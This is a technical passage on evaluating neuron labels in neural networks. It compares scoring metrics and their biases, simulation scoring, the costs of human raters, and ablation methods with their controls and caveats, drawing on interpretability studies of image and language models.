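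Precision, recall, F1 and IoU leave out inputs where the neuron is off and the concept is absent. Suppose one label is too narrow and covers only half of the inputs that activate the neuron, while another is too broad and covers all of them plus an equal number of others. F1 drops from 1 to 0.67 for both labels. Correlation includes the inputs that those scores leave out, but for an on/off neuron and a rare concept it is close to √(precision × recall), so it drops to about 0.71 in both cases.

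Low precision barely lowers maximum informedness when a concept is rare, so this score also fails to detect labels that are too narrow. With the narrowed label in this example, recall stays at 1 and specificity is still above 0.999.

F1 and IoU passed on average, but in the output layer of a scene classifier they fell for only 57% of neurons when the label was too narrow. Correlation fell for at least 97% of neurons in every setting. A strict activation threshold can cause the weak F1 and IoU result. If a neuron counts as active on far fewer inputs than contain the concept, F1 is roughly twice the recall, and recall is about the same for a random half of the concept's inputs as for all of them.

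Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the checks on ImageNet, using real subcategories and supercategories instead of random halves and doubles of each label, and the same five scores passed. The checks are a minimum standard, however, and a score that passes can still have other faults. For example, cosine similarity passes, but its success at matching neurons to their labels fell from 0.90 to 0.04 when the researchers added 1 to every activation in the bird network, while correlation's didn't change. Adding 1 makes no functional difference to the network, because the next layer can absorb a constant.

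### What this means for the class selectivity index

The class selectivity index wasn't among the 18 scores, but it uses the same two averages as the mean activation difference and shares its fault. Let γ be the base rate of the concept, m the neuron's mean activation on inputs with the concept, and r its mean on the rest. If a label covers only a random half of the concept, the mean on that half is still about m. The other half joins the rest, whose mean becomes:

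new r = r + (m − r) × γ / (2 − γ)

For a class that makes up one photograph in 1,000, this moves r by about 1/2,000 of the gap between the means. With m = 10 and r = 0.5, r rises to 0.505 and the index falls from 0.905 to 0.904. That drop is smaller than the 0.001 the test requires. If the class has 100 photographs and the neuron responds equally strongly to 40 of them, chance differences in which half remains typically move the index by about 0.01 in either direction, so the index will rise nearly as often as it falls.

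The mean activation difference behaved this way on real neurons. When the label was too narrow, it fell for only 45% to 50% of neurons in the six settings where many concepts were rare, but for over 95% in the two bird settings, where every concept appeared in at least 5% of photographs.

Unlike the mean activation difference, the index also gets worse at detecting overly broad labels as neurons become more selective. Suppose a neuron is active on Dalmatians and silent on everything else. Its average activation is much lower over all dogs than over Dalmatians, so the mean activation difference is lower for "dog" than for "Dalmatian". But the index is exactly 1 for "Dalmatian", "dog" and "animal", because the average activation outside each label is zero.

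None of this matters if the only question is which of 1,000 separate classes a neuron prefers. It also doesn't rule out using averages to find the neurons that best match a given concept. Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, compared six ways of ranking neurons in language models for a concept such as a part of speech. "Probeless", which ranks neurons by the difference between two means, agreed best with the other methods. This task compares neurons for a fixed concept, so it doesn't require choosing between a label and a narrower one that covers half of it. Agreement between methods is weak evidence of correctness, though, because methods with the same bias will also agree.

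### Neurons with a known function

The checks on halved and doubled labels show whether a score moves in the right direction. Oikarinen and colleagues also tested whether scores can find the right label among many wrong ones. They mostly used output neurons of classifiers, whose function is set by training. For example, the "Monarch butterfly" neuron should be active on Monarchs. They scored every pairing of a neuron with a label and measured how consistently the correct pairs ranked above the incorrect ones. A result of 1 means that every correct pair scored higher than every incorrect pair, and random guessing gives about 0.

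| Score | Average over ten settings | 1,000 ImageNet classes | With 400 broader categories added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| AUPRC | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| F1 and IoU | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| AUC, grouping inputs by neuron activity | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Mean activation difference | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
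| Precision | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.08 |

The last two columns come from the same image classifier. When the candidate labels are separate classes, every score in the table is nearly perfect. The researchers then added 400 broader categories, both as labels and as extra output neurons, so that the candidates for a neuron included labels broader or narrower than the correct one. Precision dropped from nearly 1 to 0.08 and the mean activation difference to 0.19, while correlation dropped only to 0.94. A score that separates classes well can therefore be almost useless for choosing between overlapping labels.

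These results are good evidence against the scores at the bottom of the table. They are weaker evidence for the exact order at the top, because output neurons are trained to match a concept and hidden neurons aren't.

### Predicting activations from the label

The best-known scoring method for language models, simulation scoring, uses correlation but applies it to a biased sample. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced it together with GPT-4 labels. A second model simulates the neuron by reading the label and a text excerpt and predicting how active the neuron will be at each token. These predictions are list c, and the score is their correlation with the neuron's real activations.

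Running a large model on every token of a big dataset takes a lot of compute, and most neurons are inactive on most text. According to Huang and colleagues, the main score therefore used only ten excerpts per neuron (top-and-random sampling), the five that activated it most strongly and five chosen at random.

A sample of five top excerpts and five random ones rarely reveals that a label is too broad. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that is active only on "2000" but is labelled "years 2000 and 2001". If the two years are equally common, the label's recall is only 50%. The five top excerpts all contain "2000", so the label predicts them correctly and can get a perfect score unless one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance of drawing at least one is about 0.5%.

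Oikarinen and colleagues measured the effect of top-and-random sampling with 25 top inputs and 25 random ones. Making the label too broad lowered correlation for only 60% of real neurons, compared with 99.9% on the full dataset. The drop is often missed because the random inputs may include none that the broader label gets wrong. If a concept appears in one input in 100, doubling the number of inputs labelled 1 mislabels about 1% of the others, and 25 random draws have a 22% chance of including at least one of these errors. In simulations of this case, the score fell 22.6% of the time. For a concept found in one input in 1,000, the chance is 2.5%, and the score fell in 2.7% of simulations. In the test on neurons with a known function, top-and-random sampling lowered correlation's average result from 0.88 to 0.66.

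This probably explains much of what Huang and colleagues found when they rechecked the labels of 300 neurons with simulation scores of at least 0.8. The average F1 was only 0.56, and neurons with higher simulation scores didn't have higher F1 scores (the correlation was −0.1), although the range from 0.8 to 1 is too narrow to show much of a trend.

The bias also affects work that optimises for the score. Bills and colleagues searched for directions that would score higher than single neurons, and Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability* reports that the average on one layer rose from 0.147 to 0.718. Because the score barely penalises broad labels, this increase doesn't establish that the directions' labels had the right scope.

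Researchers at EleutherAI describe a unit that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. A test can detect that the first label is too broad only if it includes sentences such as "the bus stop is closed", where "stop" appears but the unit should be inactive. The excerpts that activate the unit most never include such sentences, and a small random sample seldom will.

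Even with a fair sample, a low simulation score is hard to interpret. The label may be wrong, the simulating model may have misread it, or the neuron may have no simple description. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) object more generally to scoring units through written descriptions, because the score does not separate the quality of the description from the interpretability of the unit.

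One argument for still focusing on strong activations comes from *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which found that transformers concentrate the most reliable evidence for a concept in a small set of highly activated tokens. However, *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* argues that labels based on extreme activations miss information at weaker levels. Both can be right, since a high threshold may work best for detecting a concept, while testing the label still requires inputs that leave the neuron inactive.

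### Tests on generated inputs

An image or text generator can produce inputs that contain a concept even when it is rare in ordinary data. Ji and colleagues used this approach, in a method they call SIEVE, to compare "small round beards" with "curly dense coat". SIEVE's score, the activation rate, measures a label's recall on generated images. It is the share of those images that activate the neuron above the threshold for the top 1% of its activations on real photographs.

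For an ImageNet classifier, the method's labels had an average activation rate of 86%, against 58% for the best earlier method in the comparison. But the method discards labels whose rate is below the initial average and then averages the rest again, which necessarily raises the result. Without this verification step the average was 73%, which is a fairer measure of how good the proposed labels were, though discarding bad labels is useful in itself.

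A high activation rate shows that the label isn't too broad, at least for the kinds of picture the generator makes, but the label could still be too narrow. If a neuron responds to all dogs and its label is "Dalmatian", every generated Dalmatian will activate it and the label will score 100%.

Adding ordinary photographs for comparison doesn't fully solve this. Evaluators usually mark all of these photographs as lacking the concept, but some will contain it. As Oikarinen and colleagues point out, c is then missing labels from the start, just as in the missing labels test. Evaluators have tended to pair generated inputs with AUC or the mean activation difference, which change little when labels are missing. That makes sense for such data, but these scores also change little when a neuron's label is too narrow.

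Huang and colleagues avoided the problem by measuring the two kinds of error on different data. To measure recall, they had GPT-3.5 write sentences containing words that fit the label, and counted how many activated the neuron. To measure precision, they searched a large body of real text for words that activated the neuron, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each one fit the label. They combined precision and recall into an F1 score.

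Another remedy is to generate counterexamples. *Automating interpretability with agents* describes an AI agent that proposes a label for a unit, then writes examples that should activate it and examples that shouldn't. If an example outside the label activates the unit, the label is probably too narrow. This works best when the counterexamples are close to the label. For "Dalmatian", a picture of a poodle is a much better test than a picture of a teapot. The agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per unit, so labelling a network with hundreds of thousands of units would be expensive.

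Generated inputs can also differ from what the network normally processes, so a correct label can fail the test because the pictures are wrong. Ji and colleagues tried their method on a network trained on satellite images, but the generated pictures had visibly different perspectives and textures. The average activation rate was 75%, compared with 84% for a network trained on ordinary scenes.

### What human raters cost

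Most human studies of labels measure only precision, largely because it costs less. To estimate precision, raters need to label only the inputs that strongly activate the neuron. To estimate correlation, they must label every input, including those that don't activate it. In *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), Oikarinen, Yan, Kulkarni and Weng estimate that labelling 50,000 images costs about $600 for one neuron and one label. Doing this for a few thousand neurons could cost $1 million.

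Raters' mistakes matter more when a concept is rare. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) estimated that workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing platform, gave the wrong answer for about 23% of images. Suppose that 50 of 50,000 images contain the concept. A rater with that error rate would correctly mark about 39 of them and wrongly mark about 11,500 others. Even a neuron that tracked the concept perfectly would have a correlation of only about 0.04 with this rater's answers, and about 0.07 with the majority vote of three such raters. An earlier version of the study warned that false positives can outnumber true ones even when the error rate is small.

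*Beyond Top Activations* reduces the number of images needed about thirteenfold by changing how they are sampled. SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, first makes a quick guess at c. The researchers then draw four fifths of the images in proportion to how much each would contribute to the correlation if the guess were right, and the rest fully at random. An image that is 50 times as likely to be drawn as under random sampling counts for one fiftieth as much in the result. This correction, which top-and-random sampling lacks, keeps the estimate unbiased.

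To account for raters' errors, the method replaces majority voting with Bayes' rule. Suppose a concept has a prior probability of 5% and raters err 23% of the time. If all three raters say the concept is present, its probability rises to 66%. If two say yes and one says no, the probability is only 15%, although a majority vote would count the concept as present. The prior can also come from SigLIP's estimate for each image.

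Together, the two techniques cut the cost of a study of 1,000 neuron-label pairs from about $90,000 to $2,160. The study tested five labelling methods on 100 neurons in each of two image networks. The best method's labels had an average correlation of only about 0.2. A label with 20% precision and 20% recall would get roughly the same correlation for an on/off neuron and a rare concept.

The winning method, Linear Explanations, was the only one of the five designed to fit a neuron's whole range of activations. Two methods that use large language models to write the labels did no better than simpler ones, partly because they focus on the strongest activations and produce labels that are too narrow. However, Linear Explanations learns its labels from SigLIP, which the main scores also use as a prior. It still came first when the researchers combined the ratings without SigLIP, but its lead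 was smaller and all the correlations were lower, so the ranking is better supported than the figure of 0.2.

### Labels that change with the data

Picking the best-matching label after seeing a neuron's responses inflates the label's score, sometimes greatly. Suppose a neuron responds at random, and a researcher compares the 20 images that activate it most with 1,000 unrelated labels that each fit 10% of all images. A typical label will fit two of the 20, but the best of the 1,000 will usually fit seven. On 20 new images that strongly activate the neuron, that best label will fit only about two. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore recommend testing labels on data that wasn't used to produce them.

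Testing a label on new inputs from the same source is not always enough. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) described what they called an interpretability illusion in neurons of BERT, an early language model. As Oikarinen and colleagues summarise it, a neuron could look interpretable from the inputs that activated it most strongly in one dataset but seem to do something completely different in another.

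Oikarinen and colleagues attribute this partly to looking only at the strongest activations, which in effect measures only precision. This can explain some cases. Suppose a neuron responds strongly to football and more weakly to cooking, in a dataset that contains both. The top excerpts will all be about football, but the correlation between the label "football" and the neuron's activations over the whole dataset will be lower than for a correct label, because the neuron is also active on recipes.

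But if the dataset contains sports reports and no recipes, "football" can have perfect precision, recall and correlation. On a collection of recipes, the same label would have a precision of zero. No formula applied to the sports reports could reveal the problem, even if some reports were held back for testing. Only testing the label on several kinds of data, including the kind it will be used on, protects against this. OpenAI similarly warned in 2023 that because its own GPT-4 labels describe a correlation, even those with high scores could do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text.

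## How is a neuron ablated, and what should the damage be compared with?

A good selectivity score leaves open whether the network uses the neuron. To find out, an experimenter ablates the neuron, which means replacing its activation with a value that doesn't depend on the input, and measures what the network then does worse. There are four steps:

1. Choose the neuron or group of neurons, ideally by its label and before seeing any damage.
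2. Choose the replacement value.
3. Run the same test inputs through the network twice, once normally and once with the replacement in place. The later layers recompute everything from the changed value.
4. Compare the two sets of results.

In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) ablated neurons in a network small enough to test them one at a time. The network classifies handwritten digits with 94.6% accuracy on 10,000 test images and has 20 neurons in its first hidden layer. They ablated a neuron by setting its incoming weights to zero, which in this network fixes its activation at zero.

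| Neuron removed | Fall in overall accuracy | Effect on particular digits |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 44.5 points | Over 80 points lost on 1, 4, 7 and 9, about 30 on 6 and 8, under 10 on the rest |
| 3 | 25.4 points | Accuracy on 5 rose by 5.7% |
| 19 | 11.6 points | Far more damage to 1 than to any other digit |
| 6 | 1.4 points | Little effect |

Removing neuron 12 lowered overall accuracy the most, but of the four neurons, only neuron 19 is a candidate for a label that names a single digit. About 11% of the test images show a 1, so removing neuron 19 lowered accuracy by roughly as much as getting every 1 wrong would.

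### What to put in the neuron's place

Researchers mostly use one of four replacement values.

| Method | Replacement value |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 |
| Mean ablation | The neuron's average activation over a set of reference inputs |
| Resample ablation | The neuron's activation on another input, drawn at random |
| Optimal ablation | The constant that gives the lowest average loss |

Loss is a penalty that grows as the network's output gets further from the desired one. The four replacement values carry no information about the current input, yet they can do very different amounts of damage. Li and Janson (2024) explain this in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* by separating two kinds of harm. Deletion is the harm from losing the information the neuron carried. Spoofing is the harm from the replacement value itself, which later layers process as if it were real information.

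They give the example of a classifier that relies entirely on one component to tell its two possible inputs apart. Without the component's information, the classifier could do no better than give each answer a probability of 50%, and the loss would be log 2, or about 0.69. Resampling would instead give the component its value from the other input about half the time. The classifier would then give the wrong answer a probability of 100%, and the loss would be infinite.

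A replacement value can also conflict with the activations of other neurons. Forcing a "bus" neuron high while the neurons for wheels, windows and roads are inactive gives later layers a combination that may never have occurred in training, and their output can be erratic.

Optimal ablation is meant to keep spoofing as low as possible. The replacement value is:

a* = the constant a that minimises the average loss between (output with the neuron set to a) and (original output)

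By this measure, no other method in the table can do less damage than the best constant. Zero and the mean are themselves constants, and the damage from resampling is an average over many constants, which can't be lower than the damage from the best one. Any extra damage from the other three methods must therefore be spoofing.

Li and Janson compared ablation methods in GPT-2 small, using sentences in which the model has to name the person who receives something. They ablated 156 components one at a time. Each was either an attention head, which moves information between tokens, or a whole block of neurons. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. Most of the damage from zero ablation therefore came from spoofing. The figures may be quite different for single neurons.

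Optimal ablation has its own problems. The experimenter has to search for the constant, and Li and Janson acknowledge that the best one may activate mechanisms the model didn't previously use for the task. A component that always carries strong, exact information may also have no neutral value.

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) instead calls resampling "probably the most principled" choice, because each replacement is a set of activations the network has produced. This argument is weaker for a single neuron. As Li and Janson note, the other neurons in a layer usually almost determine its value, so nearly any replacement creates a combination of activations that wouldn't occur naturally.

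### Is zero neutral?

Morcos and colleagues compared setting feature maps to zero with setting them to their mean activation, in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. As they ablated more feature maps, the mean did significantly more damage than zero, so they used zero in all their other ablations. A likely reason is that these networks use ReLU, which outputs zero whenever a neuron is inactive, so the later layers already received zeros during training. Using the mean instead gives the neuron the same weak positive value on every image, and it may rarely have had that value before.

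This reasoning doesn't apply to neurons whose activations can be negative, such as the many English-specific neurons that average below zero on English text. If a neuron averages −0.3, zero ablation raises its activation instead of removing a signal.

In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) studied neurons inside attention heads. These neurons have no activation function, and their activations can be positive or negative. Most had activations centred on zero, but a minority didn't, including one whose activations had two peaks, neither at zero. The researchers therefore added the neuron's most common value to the replacements they compared. They then ablated a random half of the attention neurons in several models. The table gives the accuracy of two language models at predicting words and of the image model ViT at classifying photographs.

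| Replacement | Mistral 7B | RoBERTa | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.1% | 73.0% | 80.3% |
| Most common value | 51.3% | 52.6% | 47.7% |
| Mean | 49.7% | 51.1% | 48.7% |
| Zero | 48.0% | 48.7% | 48.7% |
| Resampled | 17.9–27.0% | 16.1–24.8% | 39.3% |

Resampling did by far the most harm in the language models. The resampled values came from random characters, random tokens or machine-written text rather than ordinary text. Gibberish isn't the whole explanation, though, because the machine-written text did the most harm in both models. The other three replacements were within about four points of each other. That is reassuring for large random groups, but it is weak evidence about the minority of neurons for which zero is an unusual value. It's worth plotting a single labelled neuron's activations before zeroing it, to see whether it belongs to that minority.

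The choice of replacement value seems to affect comparisons less than absolute amounts of damage. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, call zero arbitrary and repeat their experiments on groups of neurons in language models using the mean instead. The damage under the two methods correlated at 0.86 for groups chosen by one technique and 0.80 for groups chosen by another.

### Which inputs the average comes from

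Mean, resample and optimal ablation all need a set of reference inputs, and a badly chosen set can hide the damage completely. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that mean and resample ablation delete only information that varies across the reference inputs, so information common to all of them survives.

Suppose a bicycle neuron has an activation of 10 on every picture with a bicycle and 0 on every other picture. If the reference set contains only bicycle pictures, the mean is 10, so mean ablation leaves the activation on those pictures unchanged and shows no damage, however much the network relies on the neuron. Resampling fails in the same way, and so does optimal ablation if the constant is chosen using only bicycle pictures. If the reference set is a normal mixture in which 2% of pictures show a bicycle, the mean is 0.2, so mean ablation lowers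 the activation on bicycle pictures from 10 to 0.2.

Keeping the constant information can be useful. For example, someone studying how a language model picks a name may not want to disrupt its general grammar. But testing a label requires a reference set that includes plenty of inputs without the concept, and a replacement that is the same for inputs with and without it.

### What to measure

Accuracy changes only when an answer switches between right and wrong. If an ablation lowers the probability of the correct word from 0.9 to 0.6, the model still picks that word and its accuracy stays the same. Loss and word probabilities can measure such changes. For a model that labels text as positive or negative, a researcher can subtract the log-probability of "negative" from that of "positive" and measure how much the ablation changes the difference.

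The measured damage also depends on whether the experimenter compares the ablated network's outputs with the correct answers or with the original outputs. When Meyes and colleagues removed neuron 3, the network got some 5s right that it had previously got wrong. This is an improvement when compared with the correct answers, but Li and Janson would count it as damage because they compare with the original outputs. Their comparison is better for finding out whether the network uses a neuron at all, while comparing with the correct answers is better for finding out whether that use helps.

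### Target and off-target damage

Overall accuracy can hide the comparison that matters most for a label, between target damage (on inputs with the concept) and off-target damage (on all others). Here is an invented neuron labelled "bicycle", tested on 10,000 photographs:

| | Bicycles | Everything else | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |
| Fewer correct after ablation | 24 | about 20 | about 44 |
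| Damage | 12 points | 0.2 points | 0.44 points |

Accuracy on bicycles falls from 80% to 68%, or from 160 correct photographs to 136. Overall accuracy barely moves, because it weights each kind of damage by its share of the photographs:

overall damage = 0.02 × 12 + 0.98 × 0.2 ≈ 0.44 points

Removing this neuron made the network miss 15% of the bicycles it used to recognise, but anyone who looked only at overall accuracy would probably call the neuron unimportant.

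The fall of 24 is the net result of 30 bicycle photographs that became wrong and 6 that became right. Since the experimenter tests the same photographs before and after, only these 36 changes add uncertainty:

standard error = √(30 + 6 − (30 − 6)² / 200) / 200 ≈ 2.9 points

This gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6 to 18 points, so the damage is very unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of photographs. Treating the two runs as separate samples would ignore the pairing and overstate the standard error, at 4.3 points.

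This result doesn't establish that the label is right, even though the damage rate is 60 times as high for bicycles as for other photographs. Nearly half of the photographs that the network lost show something else, and an average drop of 0.2 points is compatible with a large drop in one class. If all 20 of the other photographs it lost came from a class of 100 motorcycle photographs, accuracy on motorcycles fell by 20 points, which is more than for bicycles. "Bicycle" would then be the wrong label, or at least too narrow. Researchers should therefore measure off-target damage separately for each class, especially those that resemble the target.

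### Controls

Even 12 points of target damage means little without knowing how much damage removing some other neuron would cause on the same 200 photographs. The network may be barely able to recognise bicycles, in which case almost any disturbance would make it worse at recognising them.

The simplest control is to remove random neurons, one at a time, and measure how much each removal damages the network's recognition of bicycles. If removing the labelled neuron does 12 points of damage and only three of 100 random neurons do at least as much, the labelled neuron is unusual. The random neurons should come from the same layer as the labelled neuron, because Morcos and colleagues found that ablations in early layers did more damage than ablations in later ones.

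Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) used a control of this kind in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, where ablation was supposed to add a behaviour. They picked neurons whose removal should make chat models refuse harmful requests, and set them to zero. The models began to refuse requests about hate and crime. When the researchers instead removed the same number of random neurons from each layer, the refusal rate changed little. They argue that comparing removals of the same size cancels out any general disruption from ablation.

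But removing the same number of neurons doesn't always disturb the network by the same amount. In a ReLU layer, many randomly chosen neurons will already output zero on a given bicycle photograph, so setting them to zero changes nothing. Ablating a "bicycle" neuron could do more damage than ablating random neurons just because it is active. A fairer comparison uses neurons that are about as active on the bicycle photographs but have different labels.

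Experimenters can also remove a random direction by subtracting the part of a layer's activations that lies along it. This tests whether the labelled neuron or direction matters more than an arbitrary one in the same layer. Zhou and colleagues' 2018 experiments with random rotations of a layer use a similar idea.

Random directions can be too easy a control for the same reason as random neurons. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (November 2026), for example, Khan, Bin Ather and colleagues studied two small Qwen models that can classify text as positive or negative. They found directions for eight emotions, which together span seven dimensions of a layer's activations. They removed all seven dimensions and tested the models on 600 tweets, using the removal of seven random dimensions as a control. They measured the size of each removal as a share of the squared length of the activations.

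| | 0.5B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| Damage from removing the emotion directions | 9.33 points | 9.67 points |
| Damage from removing random directions | 0.78 points | 0.46 points |
| Size of the emotion removal | 4.66% | 8.10% |
| Size of the random removal | 0.77% | 0.35% |
| Extra damage from emotion directions, at matched size | 2.39 points | 1.10 points |

Removing the emotion directions took away far more of the activations than removing random directions did. Before any adjustment for this difference, the emotion directions appeared 12 to 21 times as important as the random ones. When the researchers scaled the emotion removal down to the size of the random one, most of the extra damage disappeared. On sentences from film reviews, the extra damage at matched size was only 0.66 and 0.57 points, and neither figure was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

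Matching for size may be too strict, however. To match the random removal, the researchers could remove only about 40% of the emotion component in the smaller model and 20% in the larger one (because the squared length of the removed part grows with the square of the fraction removed). This measures how much harm removing the emotion directions does for a given amount of change, but not what happens when the information is entirely gone. The remaining damage may not come from losing emotion information either, because on tweets the emotion directions captured more than half of the direction that separates positive from negative text.

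A random control can show that a neuron or group matters, but not that it matters for one task in particular. Li and Subramani tested this with six tasks, including addition and science questions, and five language models. For each task they used an automatic technique to select the parts of the model that seemed to matter most. Then they removed each task's parts and measured the damage to every task:

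specificity gap = damage to a task from removing its own parts − average damage to it from removing the other tasks' parts

When the parts were attention heads and whole blocks of neurons, removing them reduced accuracy much more than removing random parts of the same number and type. The extra loss averaged 56% of the model's original accuracy. But the specificity gap was only 0.7 points, so removing another task's parts did almost as much harm. When the parts were single neurons, the gap was 29.4 points. A second selection technique gave gaps of 5.4 points for heads and blocks and 26.8 points for single neurons. The groups of single neurons were therefore fairly specific to their tasks, except that removing the group selected for a task about naming the right person didn't affect that task at all.

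Unlike a comparison of target with off-target damage, this control measures every removal on the same task, so differences in how fragile the tasks are can't distort the result.

### Double dissociation

In a double dissociation, removing one neuron harms only one task, and removing another neuron harms only a different task. For example, removing one neuron might lower the score on bicycles by 12 points and leave the score on boats unchanged, while removing another lowers the score on boats by 9 points and leaves the score on bicycles unchanged. The first result alone could mean that bicycles are easier to disrupt than boats. The second neuron's opposite result makes that explanation much less likely.

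The four neurons from the digit network don't supply one. Ablating neuron 19 mainly harms recognition of 1s. Ablating neuron 12 harms recognition of 4s, 7s and 9s, but it severely harms recognition of 1s too.

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for double dissociations in networks trained on 11 simple cognitive tasks. In one task the network must respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and in another it must report which of two stimuli is stronger. They assigned neurons to whichever of these two tasks made their activations vary more, then removed each group in turn. They scored the result with an index that rises with damage to the intended task and falls with damage to the other.

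The index was 0.59 in networks with softplus neurons, which are similar to ReLU but smoother. It was 0.00 in networks with tanh neurons, whose activations range from −1 to 1, because the collateral damage cancelled out any selective effect. Removing groups of directions from the tanh networks, instead of groups of neurons, raised the index to 0.37 when the directions had to be at right angles to each other and to 0.47 without that restriction. The two tasks were therefore at least partly separable in these networks, though not by removing neurons.

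### When removal changes nothing

Ablating neurons that carry information about a concept sometimes does no measurable damage, even when many are ablated. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) found this in a multilingual version of BERT, where each layer represents a word with 768 neurons. They ranked the neurons by how informative they were about a grammatical category, such as gender, number or tense, and set the highest-ranked ones to zero.

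In most settings, zeroing about 400 neurons in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, did not change the error rate. When errors did appear, few were the expected kind, where the model produces the right word in the wrong gender or tense. The model mostly produced common words such as "and", or meaningless punctuation. In some settings, zeroing the least informative neurons caused more of the expected errors than zeroing the most informative ones.

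The researchers then tried shifting neurons towards the values typical of another category, for example from masculine to feminine:

new activation = old activation + coefficient × (mean for the new category − mean for the old category)

The coefficient was largest for the highest-ranked neuron and fell to zero for the lowest. For gender in Spanish, using the 50 highest-ranked neurons in layer 2 by the "Probeless" method, the results were:

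| Intervention | Wrong predictions | Right word, wrong gender |
|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | 1% | 0% |
| Shifted | 49% | 37% |

Shifting the lowest-ranked neurons did not change the output, and shifting randomly chosen ones changed it little or not at all. The effect therefore depended on which neurons the researchers shifted.

Zeroing 50 neurons leaves 718 others, and the researchers hadn't hidden any words from the model, so it could probably still work out the gender from the remaining neurons. Shifting replaces the gender information with false information instead of only deleting it, and the shifts were up to eight times the normal difference between the categories. The result is good evidence that these neurons can drive the output, but weak evidence that the model depends on them in normal use.

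Still, it changes how to read the failed ablation. From the 1% error rate alone, one might have concluded that the 50 neurons had nothing to do with gender. A researcher who zeroes a labelled neuron and finds no damage should therefore also try shifting its activation before rejecting the label.

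## Does a neuron's selectivity predict the damage done by removing it?

A neuron's selectivity is a poor guide to how much removing it harms a network's overall performance, but a better guide to which inputs the network then handles worse. Two papers from 2018 report nearly the same experiment but measure the damage in these two ways, and they reach opposite conclusions about whether selective neurons are worth studying.

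### Damage to the whole network

Morcos and colleagues tested three image classifiers: a small network trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer one trained on ImageNet. They zeroed one neuron at a time and recorded how much the loss rose over the whole test set. They then calculated Spearman's rank correlation between this damage and the neuron's class selectivity index. The correlation is 1 if removing a more selective neuron always does more damage, −1 if it always does less, and about 0 if selectivity and damage are unrelated.

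The correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the damage done by removing it was 0.095 in the digit network, where removing many of the highly selective neurons had almost no effect. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing more selective neurons tended to do less damage. In the ImageNet network, removing selective neurons did no more damage than removing unselective ones. Mutual information also predicted the damage poorly, although the two were somewhat related in the earliest and latest layers of the CIFAR-10 network.

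The correlation of −0.428 can mislead because it pools all the layers. In this network, selectivity rose with depth while the damage from ablation fell, so the pooled correlation would be negative even if selectivity made no difference within any layer. When the researchers analysed each layer separately, early layers accounted for most of the negative correlation and later layers showed no relationship.

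They concluded that methods for understanding networks through their most selective neurons "may be misleading". They also suggested that selective neurons might harm a network, partly because batch normalization makes neurons less selective and networks more robust to ablation. But they had measured selectivity only for classes, and they warned that the result might not hold for simpler features. It seems not to hold for edge orientation. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, cite an experiment by Ukita in which removing neurons highly selective for edge orientation did more harm than removing less selective ones.

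### Damage to one class

Zhou and colleagues ran the same kind of ablation but also measured accuracy on each class separately. When they removed the "bed" neuron from an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms.

As with the invented bicycle neuron, damage to a small share of the images has little effect on overall accuracy, which averages over all of them. Youth hostels are one of 365 equally common classes, so a loss of 23 points there lowers overall accuracy by only about 0.06 points. Removing a neuron that lowered accuracy on every class by half a point would lower overall accuracy by 0.5 points, about eight times as much, although the change in any single class would be small. Ranking neurons by overall damage therefore makes selective neurons look unimportant even when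 removing them greatly reduces accuracy on a few classes.

The bed neuron was one of many such cases. Removing a neuron that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the "waterfall" class by 50 points and also lowered it on fountains and hot springs. For more than half of the neurons in the last convolutional layer, removal lowered accuracy on the worst-affected class by over 10 points. But removing any single neuron in the three layers tested never lowered overall accuracy by more than 1 point.

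This averaging explains Morcos and colleagues' ImageNet result better than their MNIST and CIFAR-10 results. Those two datasets have only ten classes each, so a neuron whose removal lowered accuracy on one class by 23 points would lower overall accuracy by 2.3 points, which is easy to notice. Morcos and colleagues didn't break the damage down by class, so it's unclear how many of the selective neurons in those networks caused concentrated damage when removed and how many caused almost none.

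Zhou and colleagues also correlated selectivity with both kinds of damage. Their explanation of the graphs makes sense only if the graphs show drops in accuracy as negative numbers. On that reading, the positive correlation for overall accuracy means that removing a more selective neuron did less damage, as in the earlier study, while the negative correlation for the worst-hit class means that it did more.

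This second correlation doesn't show that removing a neuron damages the class it is selective for. The total size of a neuron's incoming weights also predicted the drop in the worst-hit class, even though it contains no information about classes. Removing a neuron that strongly affects the output may badly damage some class, whatever the neuron's label.

### How large a drop would chance produce?

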